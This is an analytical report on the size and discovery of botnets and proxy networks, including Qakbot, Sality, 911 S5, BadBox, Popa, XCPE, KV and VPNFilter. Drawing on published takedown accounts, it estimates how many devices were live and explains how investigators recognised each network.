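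A week may be a reasonable estimate of how long a computer stayed infected on average. Black Lotus Labs' *Qakbot*, based on a partial view of the botnet's traffic, found that a bot sent about half of all its data on the first day and close to 90% by the seventh. The operators quickly took what they wanted from a new victim and could then sell access to someone else. But a computer that had stopped sending data might still have been infected, so the true average was probably longer.

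The security firm Secureworks directly observed one Qakbot command server in 2023. The CyberWire's *Operation Duck Hunt bags Qakbot* reports that 10,000 infected machines in 153 countries connected to it over four months, and that about half belonged to business networks. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber world hails downfall of Qakbot trojan*, Secureworks also ensured that the server passed nothing harmful on to the operators. Multiplying 10,000 by the number of servers would not give the botnet's size, because each bot tried several servers and the servers kept changing. Black Lotus Labs saw 70 to 90 new ones in a typical week of spamming, and a quarter of them lasted no more than a day.

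The best evidence comes from the removal of Qakbot. Its first-tier servers were infected computers with an extra module. The FBI had obtained the operators' encryption keys, so it could order those computers to replace the module with an FBI version, which locked the operators out. The FBI then had the computers send all traffic to its own server. When an ordinary bot connected, the server sent it a command to download a program that shut Qakbot down. Secureworks was monitoring the botnet and saw this program go out at 23:27 UTC on 25 August.

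On 29 August, Krebs on Security reported that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. Bots called in every one to four minutes, so any infected computer that was on during those four days should have received the program. The live population was therefore probably in the tens of thousands, which agrees with the estimate above and is at most about a seventh of the announced figure.

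Qakbot's size at takedown might have been larger in another month. The number of active bots rose and fell with the operators' spam campaigns, and between January and May 2023 it peaked in late March. Black Lotus Labs found that the operators tended to stop sending spam for long periods, and that the summer of 2022 was especially quiet. If the summer of 2023 was similar, the FBI took Qakbot down when it was near its smallest size of the year.

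Jessica Lyons of The Register writes that the Qakbot botnet was back within three months. The indictment instead alleges that Gallyamov's group carried on without a botnet, using "spam bomb" attacks as recently as January 2025, in which they signed an employee up for a flood of unwanted email and then tricked people at the company into giving them access to its computers. Both accounts could be true if the malware returned but never again controlled a large network. No size is known for any revived botnet.

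### Sality's eleven million addresses

Sality was known for longer than Emotet or Qakbot. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* describes how it began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. Every infected file that somebody scanned or sent to an antivirus company was a chance to discover it. Again, there seems to be no estimate of how many computers were infected that year.

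Sality later became a peer-to-peer botnet, and it kept spreading through shared folders and USB sticks without any effort from the operator. In its last eight years, it mostly installed a program that diverted cryptocurrency payments by replacing wallet addresses that victims copied with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. That was modest compared with Qakbot's income, since Qakbot's records showed fees tied to about $58 million in ransoms.

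Reports on the Sality takedown of 31 August 2026 give three very different figures for the botnet's size. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) cites two figures from Europol, the European police agency: "up to one million infected machines" at the botnet's peak and more than 11 million IP addresses over its lifetime. CrowdStrike reports over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the operation.

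Some press reports confused the different measures of Sality's size. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices, but Europol had counted IP addresses. Because devices' addresses changed over those 23 years, the number of devices could be several times smaller. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) presented the historical peak in its headline as if it were the current size. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gave no size.

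The figure of 15,000 is probably a good measure of the live population because of how the operation worked. Each bot kept a list of "super peers", infected computers that other machines could reach from the internet. It checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online and eventually dropped those that did not answer. Sality could not verify who was on its network, so CrowdStrike joined it, made bots discard the real super peers and put its own sinkholes in their place. Most bots were behind home or office routers and could not be contacted directly, but they lost the rest of their lists when they next checked in with a sinkhole.

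Any Sality bot that was running would thus have revealed itself within about an hour of having a sinkhole on its list. Computers that were off would have been missed at first, so 15,000 may be slightly low. Even so, police and CrowdStrike dismantled Sality when it had about 1.5% of the machines it had at its peak, which Europol does not date. The decline may simply reflect people throwing out old computers, since the operator could not easily replace the code that infected files. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

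### Why the takedowns came when they did

| Botnet | First identified | Largest published count | Evidence of live bots at takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | June 2014 | 1.6 million computers, by address, in ten months | About 2,000 US computers received the police file in 2021 |
| Qakbot | 2007 or 2008 | Over 700,000 computers, period disputed | Tens of thousands of computers cleaned in 2023 |
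| Sality | 2003 | Up to 1 million machines at its peak | Over 15,000 machines in 2026 |

The gap between identification and takedown was more than six years for Emotet, about 15 for Qakbot and 23 for Sality. Nothing in the accounts of the three operations suggests that police acted because a botnet had reached a certain size.

Police first needed access to Emotet's servers, which they could get only within their own jurisdictions. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part in the operation. In *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet*, Schneier (2021) quotes a report that the operation took more than two years of coordinated work.

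Qakbot's servers were harder to reach. Secureworks found that before the Emotet takedown they were spread over the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia, but that by 2023 the most important ones had been in Russia for two and a half years. American police had little chance of seizing servers there, so they took over the first tier of infected computers instead, which required the operators' encryption keys.

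Legal authority also affected the timing. The FBI's count of Qakbot infections ended on 15 June 2023, and it applied for its warrant on 21 August, four days before the removal began. The application relied on a rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more US court districts, and asked for 14 days. The Emotet operation used a series of such warrants. Newman wanted a fourth because the third had expired on 19 February, even though foreign police had made the change to the server.

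Sality is the clearest example, because the means of attacking it had existed for years. CrowdStrike says the botnet's protocol behaved as it had 20 years earlier, and that defenders had used the same class of technique against other peer-to-peer botnets in 2014 and 2017. Europol had been helping police find Sality's infrastructure since 2017. The takedown still required extensive engineering (Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike called it the company's most complex botnet takeover) and an agreement between four countries to act against the web addresses from which bots could still download malware.

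The harm that brought Emotet and Qakbot to police attention did not require many bots. The FBI's Emotet case began with one school district. In one of the two ransomware attacks that the U.S. Department of Justice describes in detail, investigators traced the Qakbot infection to a computer on the victim's network, and the company lost more than $10 million. A botnet a hundredth the size of Qakbot could have caused the same loss and might have prompted the same investigation. Size may still have had some influence, since police are unlikely to spend years on a botnet that harms nobody.

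## Proxy networks that grew to millions of devices: 911 S5 and infected TV boxes

The owner of a device in a residential proxy network usually has no reason to complain, because the device keeps working and the operator makes money from customers who pay to send traffic through the owner's internet connection. Emotet and Qakbot, by contrast, gave victims clear reasons to complain, including stolen bank details and ransomware. Several of the largest botnets of recent years made money by selling proxy access, and some ran for years before outsiders described them as botnets.

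### What the customer buys

Few ordinary visitors come from data-centre IP addresses, so a website can block a suspicious one with less risk of turning away a real customer than if it blocked a home address. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) notes that traffic from real households can get past banks' and retailers' location and reputation checks. Customers of proxy services use such traffic to copy websites in bulk, commit advertising fraud and break into accounts.

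NetNut, a proxy service owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies, charged between $3.50 and $15 per gigabyte when it opened in 2017, according to Synthient's *Popa*. Popa is a software development kit (SDK) that turns a user's device into a relay. An SDK is ready-made code that app makers build into their programs.

When an app containing Popa starts, the device checks with a server whether it should join the network. If so, it registers, receives a list of relay servers, and opens a connection that it keeps open. A customer's request for a web page travels over that connection to the device, which fetches the page and sends it back the same way.

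Each device brings in very little money. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the administrator of 911 S5 took in about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $1.8 million a month. If he had a million machines for sale at a time, each brought in about $1.80 a month. At NetNut's lowest 2017 price, $1.80 would have bought about half a gigabyte of traffic, less than many households use streaming television in an evening.

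These networks grow so large partly because each device earns little and partly because customers want a wide choice of IP addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) states that a robust service needs millions of home IP addresses.

### Quiet devices and a public service

A relay doesn't have to scan for victims or attack anyone on the operator's orders, so a network telescope would receive nothing from it unless a customer chose to scan. Its connection to the relay server could be mistaken for that of almost any streaming app. Customers may do a lot of damage, but their activity is spread across many households, so the websites they target receive very little from each one.

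Qurium (2026), which hosts websites for media organisations, reports that in May 2026 somebody copied the website of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism through about 1.35 million IP addresses on more than 7,300 networks. A limit of ten requests per address would still have let through up to 13.5 million requests. The copying was obvious overall, but hardly any single address did enough to be identified as a bot.

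Operators cannot hide the service itself in the same way, because customers have to find it. 911 S5 offered customers a program to download from servers in the United States. NetNut had a website with published prices, and its parent company's shares traded on NASDAQ. In one week of June 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed 316 distinct clusters of attackers using what it suspected were NetNut's relays.

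Anyone suspicious of such a service could therefore buy access and record the addresses it supplied. The addresses would reveal a lot about the network's size but almost nothing about how the devices had joined, because some people agree to share their connection, often for payment, and their traffic looks the same from outside as traffic from a hijacked device. To show that a proxy service is a botnet, an investigator has to find the software on the devices and check whether the owners were asked for consent.

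Synthient made that connection for NetNut on 17 June 2026. It ran Popa on one of its own devices, sent a request with an unusual label to NetNut's gateway, and saw the request come out of that device. NetNut had been selling proxies for nine years by then.

### 911 S5

The indictment of YunHe Wang, 911 S5's alleged administrator, dates the network's construction to 2014. His malware allegedly spread through VPN programs including MaskVPN and DewVPN. He rented about half of his servers from American hosting companies, and American investigators could in principle have reached most of the operation.

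American authorities estimate that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from 911 S5's IP addresses during the pandemic, with confirmed losses above $5.9 billion. They also link the network to more than 47,000 suspect applications for disaster loans. 911 S5 used 613,841 IP addresses in the United States over its lifetime, so if the criminals spread the unemployment claims evenly, about one would have come from each address. An unemployment office would have seen nothing odd in a single claim from one address. Matching the claims to 911 S5 required a list of the network's addresses, which presumably came later.

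The card fraud that led investigators to the network caused an actual loss of about $254,000, less than a twenty-thousandth of the unemployment losses. Criminals in Ghana and the United States placed about 2,525 orders at the military's online store, but most of them failed. The store had its own investigators, who had a reason to ask where the orders came from.

Researchers and journalists examined 911 S5 in 2022, so that is the latest reasonable date for its recognition. The service had operated for about eight years when it closed that July. It later returned as CloudRouter. Police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024, and in the same operation authorities seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers belonging to the old and new services. The announcement gives no size for the revived network.

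The 19 million addresses attributed to 911 S5 were counted over its whole life up to July 2022, so computers that changed address must have inflated the total greatly. The Department says the network contained "millions" of computers, which is also a lifetime total. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever", but no published count shows how many of its computers were online at once.

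SocksEscort, which sold access to infected home routers until police closed it in 2026, gives some idea of how far a network's total address count might exceed the number of devices it offers at one time. It had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020, or about 46 for each of the roughly 8,000 routers it listed in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Global Operation Disrupts SocksEscort Proxy Botnet, Seizes 34 Domains and $3.5 Million*.

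Bigpanzi, a botnet of TV boxes that began no later than 2015, had a much lower ratio of addresses to bots. Daily Security Review's *Bigpanzi Botnet Targets 170k Android TV Set Top Boxes* reports 1.3 million addresses over a period of months and about 170,000 active bots a day, or roughly eight addresses per bot. The daily figure came from a sinkhole. QiAnXin XLab set it up by registering two of the operators' expired domains, as HotHardware's *Security Report Blows The Whistle On A Massive Android TV Botnet Campaign* explains.

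911 S5 would have had about 2.5 million computers online at a time if the share online matched Bigpanzi's, or about 400,000 if it matched SocksEscort's. The lower figure is probably closer, because SocksEscort's total, like 911 S5's, covers several years. Neither network used the same kind of device as 911 S5, so either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

### BadBox, from one TV box to ten million

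The first BadBox botnet came to light in April 2023, when the researcher Daniel Milisic noticed that a T95 Android TV box he had bought was communicating with websites he didn't recognise, according to Bitsight's *BADBOX Botnet Is Back*. Nobody seems to know when the botnet began. Its code resembles Triada, a family of phone malware that appeared around 2016, so it probably began no earlier than that.

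By October 2023, HUMAN Security had observed more than 74,000 phones, tablets and TV boxes infected with BadBox. Bitsight later saw over 192,000 infected devices. About 160,000 of them were models that nobody had previously linked to BadBox, including a Yandex television and a Hisense phone.

Investigators were already tracking BadBox when its successor, BadBox 2.0, grew after the 2024 disruption, so they recognised the new botnet partly by its resemblance to the original. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) put BadBox 2.0 at about 1 million devices in March 2025, and by July Google put it at more than 10 million.

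The botnet's reported size grew 135-fold in 21 months. Some of that growth must have been real, because shops kept selling the boxes and some devices became infected through apps. But a rise from 1 million to 10 million in four months would have required about 75,000 new infections a day. More likely, investigators were finding devices that were already infected, as Bitsight evidently did when it identified new models. The original BadBox may also have been well above 74,000 devices when Milisic opened his box.

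### Popa's four years

Synthient found that an earlier version of Popa, called Moneytiser, had been running since at least 29 May 2020. The oldest sample under the Popa name dates from March 2022, which fits the four years given in Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026).

Defenders found parts of Popa several times before they understood the whole. While studying the Vo1d botnet in February 2025, QiAnXin XLab found Popa among the extra components that Vo1d could download. XLab published nine of the domain names that Popa used. It said Vo1d had reached 1.6 million televisions, but that figure is not a count of Popa's relays, because not every device in Vo1d necessarily ran Popa.

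In early June 2025, the operation against BadBox 2.0 redirected many of Popa's domains to sinkholes, and Popa's operators replaced them at once. Qurium lists eight domains in sinkholes and 32 new ones registered between 5 and 16 June. The operators evidently knew what had happened and were able to recover, but the defenders were concentrating on BadBox.

That November, Google's malware scanner for Android flagged SmartTube, a popular open-source program for watching YouTube on televisions. Qurium later found Popa's code in the versions that had been tampered with, the first from June. By the end of 2025, outsiders had captured samples, published command domains, operated sinkholes and received an antivirus alert, but nobody had publicly connected this evidence with a proxy company.

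Qurium made the connection because customers of the network had attacked websites that Qurium protects. The geographic spread of the 1.35 million addresses reminded its researchers of Vo1d, so they looked up the domains that XLab had published a year earlier. From these they found 46 control domains, more than 300 relay servers and nearly 5,000 samples in VirusTotal, a public archive of suspicious files. Most of the samples came from apps for watching pirated films and sport. Qurium, Synthient, Nokia and Krebs on Security published their findings together on 18 June 2026.

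Two weeks later the FBI seized hundreds of domains. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices, but warned that proxy networks are extremely hard to size. It is unclear how many of those devices Popa had in February 2025, when XLab first described the component. If XLab's description counts as recognition, the usual figure of 2 million dates from more than a year afterward.

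Alarum rejects the word "botnet". It told Krebs on Security that the software shares bandwidth without compromising devices, and that NetNut strongly emphasizes notice and consent. Moishi Kramer, the NetNut executive whose former company developed Popa, said his company had sold the code about five years earlier and that he did not control the domains. Synthient accepts that its test cannot show what NetNut knew about how app makers used the software.

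The evidence on consent is much less favourable to Alarum. Synthient examined apps from more than 20 publishers and found none that asked the user's permission, even though the latest version of Popa includes an optional consent window. Qurium found consent components in an early version, but the program never called them. Both firms examined only samples, and the apps they chose may have been among the worst. Still, if asking for consent had been normal, at least one of the publishers in Synthient's sample would probably have done it.

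Proxy code in a television app is too common to be suspicious by itself. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Spur, another firm that tracks proxies, found such code in 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung televisions. An analyst who found Popa in another app could reasonably have classified it as an unpleasant way of making money and not investigated further.

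The seizure badly damaged NetNut but did not shut it down. Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* describes traffic falling sharply as each domain was seized, but reports that major parts of NetNut's infrastructure were still running, mainly in European data centres. A proxy company can also survive the loss of its own devices by renting a competitor's. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw this after its action against IPIDEA in January 2026, and many resellers sold NetNut's relays under their own brands.

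### XCPE and the boxes that passed Google's tests

XCPE was a backdoor in the permanent software of Android TV boxes and some karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong put it there deliberately and sold access to criminals. Videostrong had not answered questions from two news outlets by the time they published. Google found the backdoor in devices made over multiple years but has not given a starting date.

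Many infected devices in earlier cases were uncertified boxes of obscure origin, but some XCPE models had Google's certification. They passed Google's tests because the malicious code loaded only after the customer first switched the device on. The code then disabled Android's malware scanner. If the owner deleted the main program, the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart.

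Synthient's research on Kimwolf, which had spread to TV boxes through proxy services, helped lead to the discovery. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the research drew the interest of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body. The two organizations bought popular TV boxes and took them apart. Boxes from one brand, MECOOL, contained Videostrong's malware and several proxy programs.

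Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers, endorsed MECOOL's boxes in 2023. If those boxes already contained the backdoor, thousands of unusually technical customers may have owned one for three years without any of them publicly explaining what it did. Even in that audience, most people have no reason to record what their television sends over the network.

Google and its partners cut off XCPE's servers in the last week of October 2026 and announced it on 2 November. At takedown they counted more than 1.3 million devices, a figure that Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, called "highly conservative". The investigators must have recognised XCPE earlier, but they have not published a count from then.

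The announcement also gives a figure of 10 million for devices that Videostrong's criminal customers had infected by other means. Google expected those customers to lose access to the devices because it had taken their command domains as well. *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) can be read as including the 10 million in the same botnet, but *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) makes clear that they were infected through other routes and by other families of malware. Many of them are not Android devices. At least a dozen kinds of malware were involved, so the 10 million is a total for several operators and is weak evidence of how large any one botnet became.

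### BadBox 3.0 and the noise of advertising fraud

News of BadBox 3.0 came three weeks after the XCPE announcement. Its TV boxes played video advertisements in a window that the owner could not see, and sent advertisers false data indicating that the viewer was using a well-known streaming app. Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, reports a peak of about 40 billion advertisement requests a day, more than 4% of the connected-television traffic that HUMAN Security observed. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* calls BadBox 3.0 the largest advertising fraud ever disclosed.

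Nobody has published the number of infected devices, and it can't be worked out from the peak traffic alone. That traffic could have come from a million boxes each making a request every two seconds, or from 10 million each making one every 22 seconds. IP addresses don't help much either, because about 40% of the requests for one of the apps that the boxes imitated came through residential proxies. For those requests, the advertiser would have seen the proxy's address, which may not have been the address of the box that sent the request.

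The available counts cover only parts of the operation. One online repository of the malware's components received 367,023 download requests in a month, but a box could make several requests or use one of three other sources. The boxes served eleven proxy networks, one of which, PXYEDGE, claimed about 200,000 relays. PXYEDGE's domain dates from March 2026, which is the closest available date for the start of BadBox 3.0. However, the operators of BadBox 3.0 had reused parts of both earlier botnets, and other pieces may be older.

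HUMAN Security specialises in advertising fraud, and the false requests apparently exposed BadBox 3.0. Antivirus products detected almost none of the newer components. If the operators had only rented out the boxes as relays, they would have given advertisers far less evidence and might well have stayed hidden longer.

### Whether anyone had seen them

| Network | Earliest known activity | Route to recognition | Published size |
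|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | 2014 | Research and press coverage in 2022; police arrived through card fraud | "Millions" of computers over its lifetime |
| BadBox | Unknown | One buyer's suspicions, April 2023 | Over 74,000 devices, October 2023 |
| BadBox 2.0 | Growth after the 2024 disruption | Investigators tracking the first BadBox | About 1 million in March 2025, over 10 million by July |
| Popa | May 2020, under another name | A component of Vo1d in February 2025; the copying of websites in May 2026 | At least 2 million devices, July 2026 |
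| XCPE | Unknown, but "multiple years" before 2026 | Examination of TV boxes, at least in part | Over 1.3 million devices, November 2026 |
| BadBox 3.0 | Unknown; one proxy domain dates from March 2026 | False advertising requests, apparently | None |

The networks in the table share some devices, so adding up their sizes would count those devices more than once. Google Threat Intelligence Group found NetNut's relay software in BadBox 2.0, and XCPE also installed it. A single XCPE device could run as many as three proxy programs. Researchers who bought access to three services might therefore find the same device in all of them.

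911 S5 and Popa were openly visible as businesses. Their customers knew what they were buying, and banks, websites and security firms constantly recorded traffic from their relays. But for a long time outsiders lacked proof that the devices' owners had not agreed to take part. Outsiders had the Popa software and a list of domains for more than a year before anyone publicly linked them to NetNut.

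There is a stronger case that XCPE and the first BadBox went unseen. Their relays must have appeared in the same records as everyone else's, but there is no sign that outsiders knew of the backdoors until somebody examined the boxes. BadBox 3.0 is an intermediate case, because its advertising traffic was huge but its malware was almost unknown to antivirus firms.

A proxy network can be discovered before it reaches a million devices. Milisic examined one TV box, and what he found in it would have been just as incriminating if the manufacturer had sold only a few hundred. A larger network does put more boxes in the hands of people who would inspect them, although most buyers never do.

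A larger network can make it harder to test a proxy service by sending labelled requests through it and checking whether any come out of the investigator's own device. If the service picks relays at random, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a network of 10,000 devices, and a 1 in 2 million chance in a network the size of Popa. Letting customers choose a city or an internet provider would make a match much more likely. The requests are also small enough to send in bulk, so the main obstacle during NetNut's first nine years was probably that few people had thought to try this.

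## Small networks found with a few hundred or a few thousand devices

Outsiders have also found networks thousands of times smaller than Popa or XCPE. In October 2026, *skynox7*, from the security firm GreyNoise, described 143 hijacked devices in 34 countries. GreyNoise records attacks on its own decoy devices, but this discovery began with a product demonstration.

During the demonstration, the organisation watching it noticed that some addresses in its sign-in logs were on GreyNoise's list of malicious addresses. They were home addresses in places where its staff might live, so the logins could have been genuine, since an employee might have had a device at home that belonged to a residential proxy network. IntelFusions' *Hackers hijack 143 edge devices to resell their bandwidth* (2026) reports that several users signing in from the same home address gave the intrusion away. The organisation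 later confirmed that the intrusion was serious.

The 143 devices were a separate finding. The intrusion prompted GreyNoise to look into how attackers abuse residential proxies, and it came across someone breaking into storage boxes, video recorders and SAP business servers through known flaws. The intruder installed Pawns.app, a program that pays people to share their internet connection, and collected the money through an account called skynox7. The shared account probably made it much easier to link devices that had little else in common.

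The 143 devices are a borderline case of a botnet. The intruder left a login key on some of them as a way back in, but the proxy company decided what traffic they carried. They were also only one supplier's contribution to a commercial proxy network that was presumably far larger. Still, one operator had enrolled these hijacked machines, and an outsider recognised this when the group was very small by the standards of most botnet statistics.

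### Nine thousand routers and thirty requests

On 17 March 2025, an AI tool that GreyNoise uses to pick out unusual traffic flagged three web requests. The company's researchers began investigating the next day. According to GreyNoise (2025), the requests were part of a campaign, later known as AyySSHush, against ASUS home routers.

The attackers got in by guessing passwords or bypassing the login page, then used a software flaw to run commands. They switched on the router's built-in remote login feature, moved it to an unusual port, added their own key and turned off logging. Since they installed no malware, antivirus firms had no file to capture, and the altered settings survived restarts and software updates.

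GreyNoise's sensors received only 30 related requests in three months. A single Mirai bot probing at its slowest rate would have hit Merit's telescope about 46,000 times in the same period. The telescope would not have recorded requests like these, since it records only opening packets. The discovery depended on the GreyNoise decoys that ran complete ASUS factory software, because none of its other decoys received the requests.

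Counting the victims was much easier than finding the campaign, because the attackers' login feature had to accept connections from the internet and anyone who scanned for it could see it. Data from the scanning company Censys showed nearly 9,000 compromised routers on 27 May. The number was still rising, so there were probably fewer in March, when GreyNoise recognised the campaign. GreyNoise waited until 28 May to publish so that it could coordinate with governments and companies.

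Six days earlier, the French firm Sekoia had announced that it had identified more than 5,500 hijacked devices, whose operator was apparently using them to watch other people's attacks. SecurityWeek reports that its sources consider the two discoveries connected. If they are right, and the two firms were working separately, the operation was easier to find than one would infer from the 30 requests.

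### LapDogs and the false police certificate

LapDogs was a network of about 1,000 devices, mostly small-office routers, that hackers linked to China used to disguise where their attacks came from. Researchers call this an operational relay box (ORB) network. SecurityScorecard's *Checking all the Boxes* (2025) distinguishes ORB networks from botnets because their operators use them more discreetly, mainly for espionage, but LapDogs still meets the usual definition of a botnet.

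The investigation started from the hackers' attacks on critical infrastructure in Taiwan. Talos, the security unit of the networking company Cisco, had described the long campaign and listed the malicious files involved. SecurityScorecard found from records of test runs that one of those files contacted a particular domain. The server behind the domain had presented a certificate, the digital document that identifies a server when it sets up an encrypted connection. The certificate was labeled as coming from the Los Angeles Police Department, although the server was in Taiwan.

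Every device infected with LapDogs created its own certificate, but all the certificates contained the same false police details. The researchers searched internet scans for those details and for the way infected devices answered encrypted connections. The answers alone would not have been enough, since many small web servers answer the same way. Using both clues, the researchers found more than 1,000 infected devices.

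The certificates also include their creation dates, which give LapDogs an unusually detailed growth history. The earliest dates from 6 September 2023, and the next from 19 January 2024. After that the operators added devices in small batches. SecurityScorecard sorted them into 162 groups, none with more than 60 devices and 53 with only one. Nearly 90% of the network was in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. CyberScoop's *Stealth China-linked ORB network gaining footholds in US, East Asia* reports that the researchers thought the operators had probably kept the network small on purpose.

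That history covers only the devices that were still infected when SecurityScorecard looked. The server that prompted the search no longer presented the police certificate, and the researchers suspect that defenders had dealt with some nodes one by one over the years for suspicious activity. Those defenders would have seen traces of LapDogs without recognising that the nodes belonged to a network.

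LapDogs ran for at least 21 months before the public report in June 2025. Its size had little to do with its discovery, because the file from the attacks in Taiwan would have led to the same certificate if the network had contained 100 devices instead of 1,000.

### The KV botnet's hundred routers

Traffic to Guam led to the discovery of an even smaller group of routers. Lumen's *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*, published in December 2023, describes the KV botnet, which had been active since at least February 2022. One part, the KV cluster, relayed traffic for hackers working for the Chinese state and usually had fewer than 100 bots in any month. The other, the JDY cluster, was used to look for potential targets and averaged about 800 bots.

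Lumen runs a large part of the internet's backbone, so it can see connections between devices that belong to other people. Its researchers were studying a different operation against similar routers when they noticed a server distributing malware that didn't match that operation. They began watching the devices that contacted the server. One, a NETGEAR small-office firewall, held a connection open for days and moved a large amount of data to or from an address at an internet provider in Guam.

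The researchers then looked for other addresses in Guam communicating with the same kinds of device and found only two hidden chains of relays, a pattern rare enough to be suspicious. They linked it to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft believes is preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

Very little else would have exposed the KV cluster. Its malware ran only in memory, deleted its files and disguised itself as a program already on the device. The server that distributed it accepted connections for about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals. Many JDY bots were already on lists of devices that scan the internet, but those lists don't distinguish them from other infected routers.

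It is unclear how long the botnet went unrecognised. Uren (2026) writes in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that it was used for two years before it was detected. But Lumen wrote in 2026 that it had monitored the JDY cluster since 2022, and the relay traffic it described began in July 2022. If Lumen understood what it was watching at the time, it recognised the botnet in less than a year. However, Lumen also searched stored records for earlier activity, so it may have reconstructed part of this history later.

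The operators could apparently have built a much larger network. A judge signed the first warrant for the FBI's takedown on 6 December 2023, and the operation removed the malware from "hundreds" of American routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The operators tried to regain control of them. According to Lumen's *KV-botnet*, their server contacted 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December, including 2,158 NETGEAR firewalls of the type they favoured, about a third of all such firewalls online worldwide. Lumen blocked their servers, and the KV cluster did not recover.

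The JDY cluster fell from about 1,500 bots to 650 in January 2024, but by mid-2026 it had more than 1,500 again. Lumen found that it mostly scanned addresses belonging to the US military and associated organisations, rather than scanning the whole internet, which would have drawn attention. This targeting keeps the probes away from most network telescopes, but it sends them to organisations that are more likely than most to investigate.

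### Raptor Train's three years

Raptor Train, another botnet of routers, cameras and storage devices, was larger, and its history gives more support to the idea that size affects detection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes it to Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing working for the Chinese state. Lumen traces the botnet back to May 2020 but discovered it only in mid-2023, while investigating compromised routers.

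Raptor Train's growth sped up sharply just before its discovery. Lumen saw no more than about five command servers at a time between 2020 and 2022. By mid-June 2023 the botnet had at least 10,000 infected devices, and a new campaign took it above 60,000 active devices by the end of the month. The U.S. Department of Justice dates Lumen's identification of the botnet to July. Raptor Train seems to have gone unrecognised for three years at around 10,000 devices or fewer, then been found within weeks of a sixfold increase. The timing is consistent with growth having exposed the botnet, but it may be a coincidence.

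The September 2024 takedown announcement reported more than 200,000 devices, and SecurityWeek puts the total over four years at about 260,000. Both figures are much higher than the number of bots active at one time, which averaged about 30,000 in August 2024, so the botnet was at roughly half its peak active size when the FBI disabled it.

Lumen also found that a device stayed in Raptor Train for only 17 days on average, because most copies of the malware did not survive a restart. To keep 30,000 bots active, the operators would have needed about 1,800 infections a day, or about 760,000 over the 14 months from June 2023, almost four times the number of devices reported. Either the operators repeatedly infected the same devices, which would have been easy if the owners never fixed the flaw, or the reported total is too low.

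One of Raptor Train's command domains entered Cisco's ranking of popular domains in June 2024 and Cloudflare's top million that August. By then Lumen had known about the botnet for a year. The rankings may have helped the operators, since some security tools automatically trust popular domains.

### VPNFilter's half a million routers

VPNFilter seems at first to support a detection threshold in the hundreds of thousands. On 23 May 2018, Cisco's Talos unit announced that the malware had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries. Morris (2018), in *500,000 Devices Infected With Malware That Could Cut Users Off*, reports that Talos had "high confidence" that the Russian government was responsible, because the malware shared code with an earlier attack. Tom's Hardware's *Cisco* dates the first infections to 2016 or earlier.

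But investigators knew about VPNFilter well before the announcement. Trend Micro's *Reboot Your Routers* says the FBI had been investigating since August 2017, when the malware infected the home router of someone in Pittsburgh. The owner volunteered the router, and investigators monitored its traffic and learned that restarting it removed the later stages of the malware. The router would have been just as useful to them if VPNFilter had infected only a few thousand others. Nobody has published an estimate of the botnet's size in August 2017.

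Trend Micro also says researchers had been following VPNFilter's scanning since 2016. They may have recognised the botnet almost from the start, or they may have matched older scans to it afterwards, as happened with Mirai.

Talos had been working on VPNFilter with other companies and police for months, but according to CircleID (2018) it published before finishing its research because of the potential threat. Infections in Ukraine had risen sharply at the beginning of May, which suggested that an attack might be close. The FBI obtained a warrant to seize a domain that the malware relied on. The figure of half a million therefore reflects VPNFilter's size when defenders decided they could no longer wait, and it was probably smaller when they first recognised it.

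### Why small size did not protect them

| Network | Earliest known activity | Recognised by | Published size nearest to recognition | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skynox7 devices | Unknown | October 2026 | At least 143 | Research prompted by an unrelated intrusion |
| AyySSHush | Unknown | March 2025 | Nearly 9,000, two months later | Three unusual requests to decoy routers |
| LapDogs | September 2023 | June 2025 | Over 1,000 | A file from attacks in Taiwan, then a certificate |
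| KV botnet | February 2022 | 2022 or 2023 | About 100 relays and 800 scanners | A malware server that didn't fit another case |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | July 2023 | Over 60,000 | An investigation of compromised routers |
| VPNFilter | 2016 | August 2017, possibly earlier | At least 500,000, nine months later | One infected home router, for the FBI |
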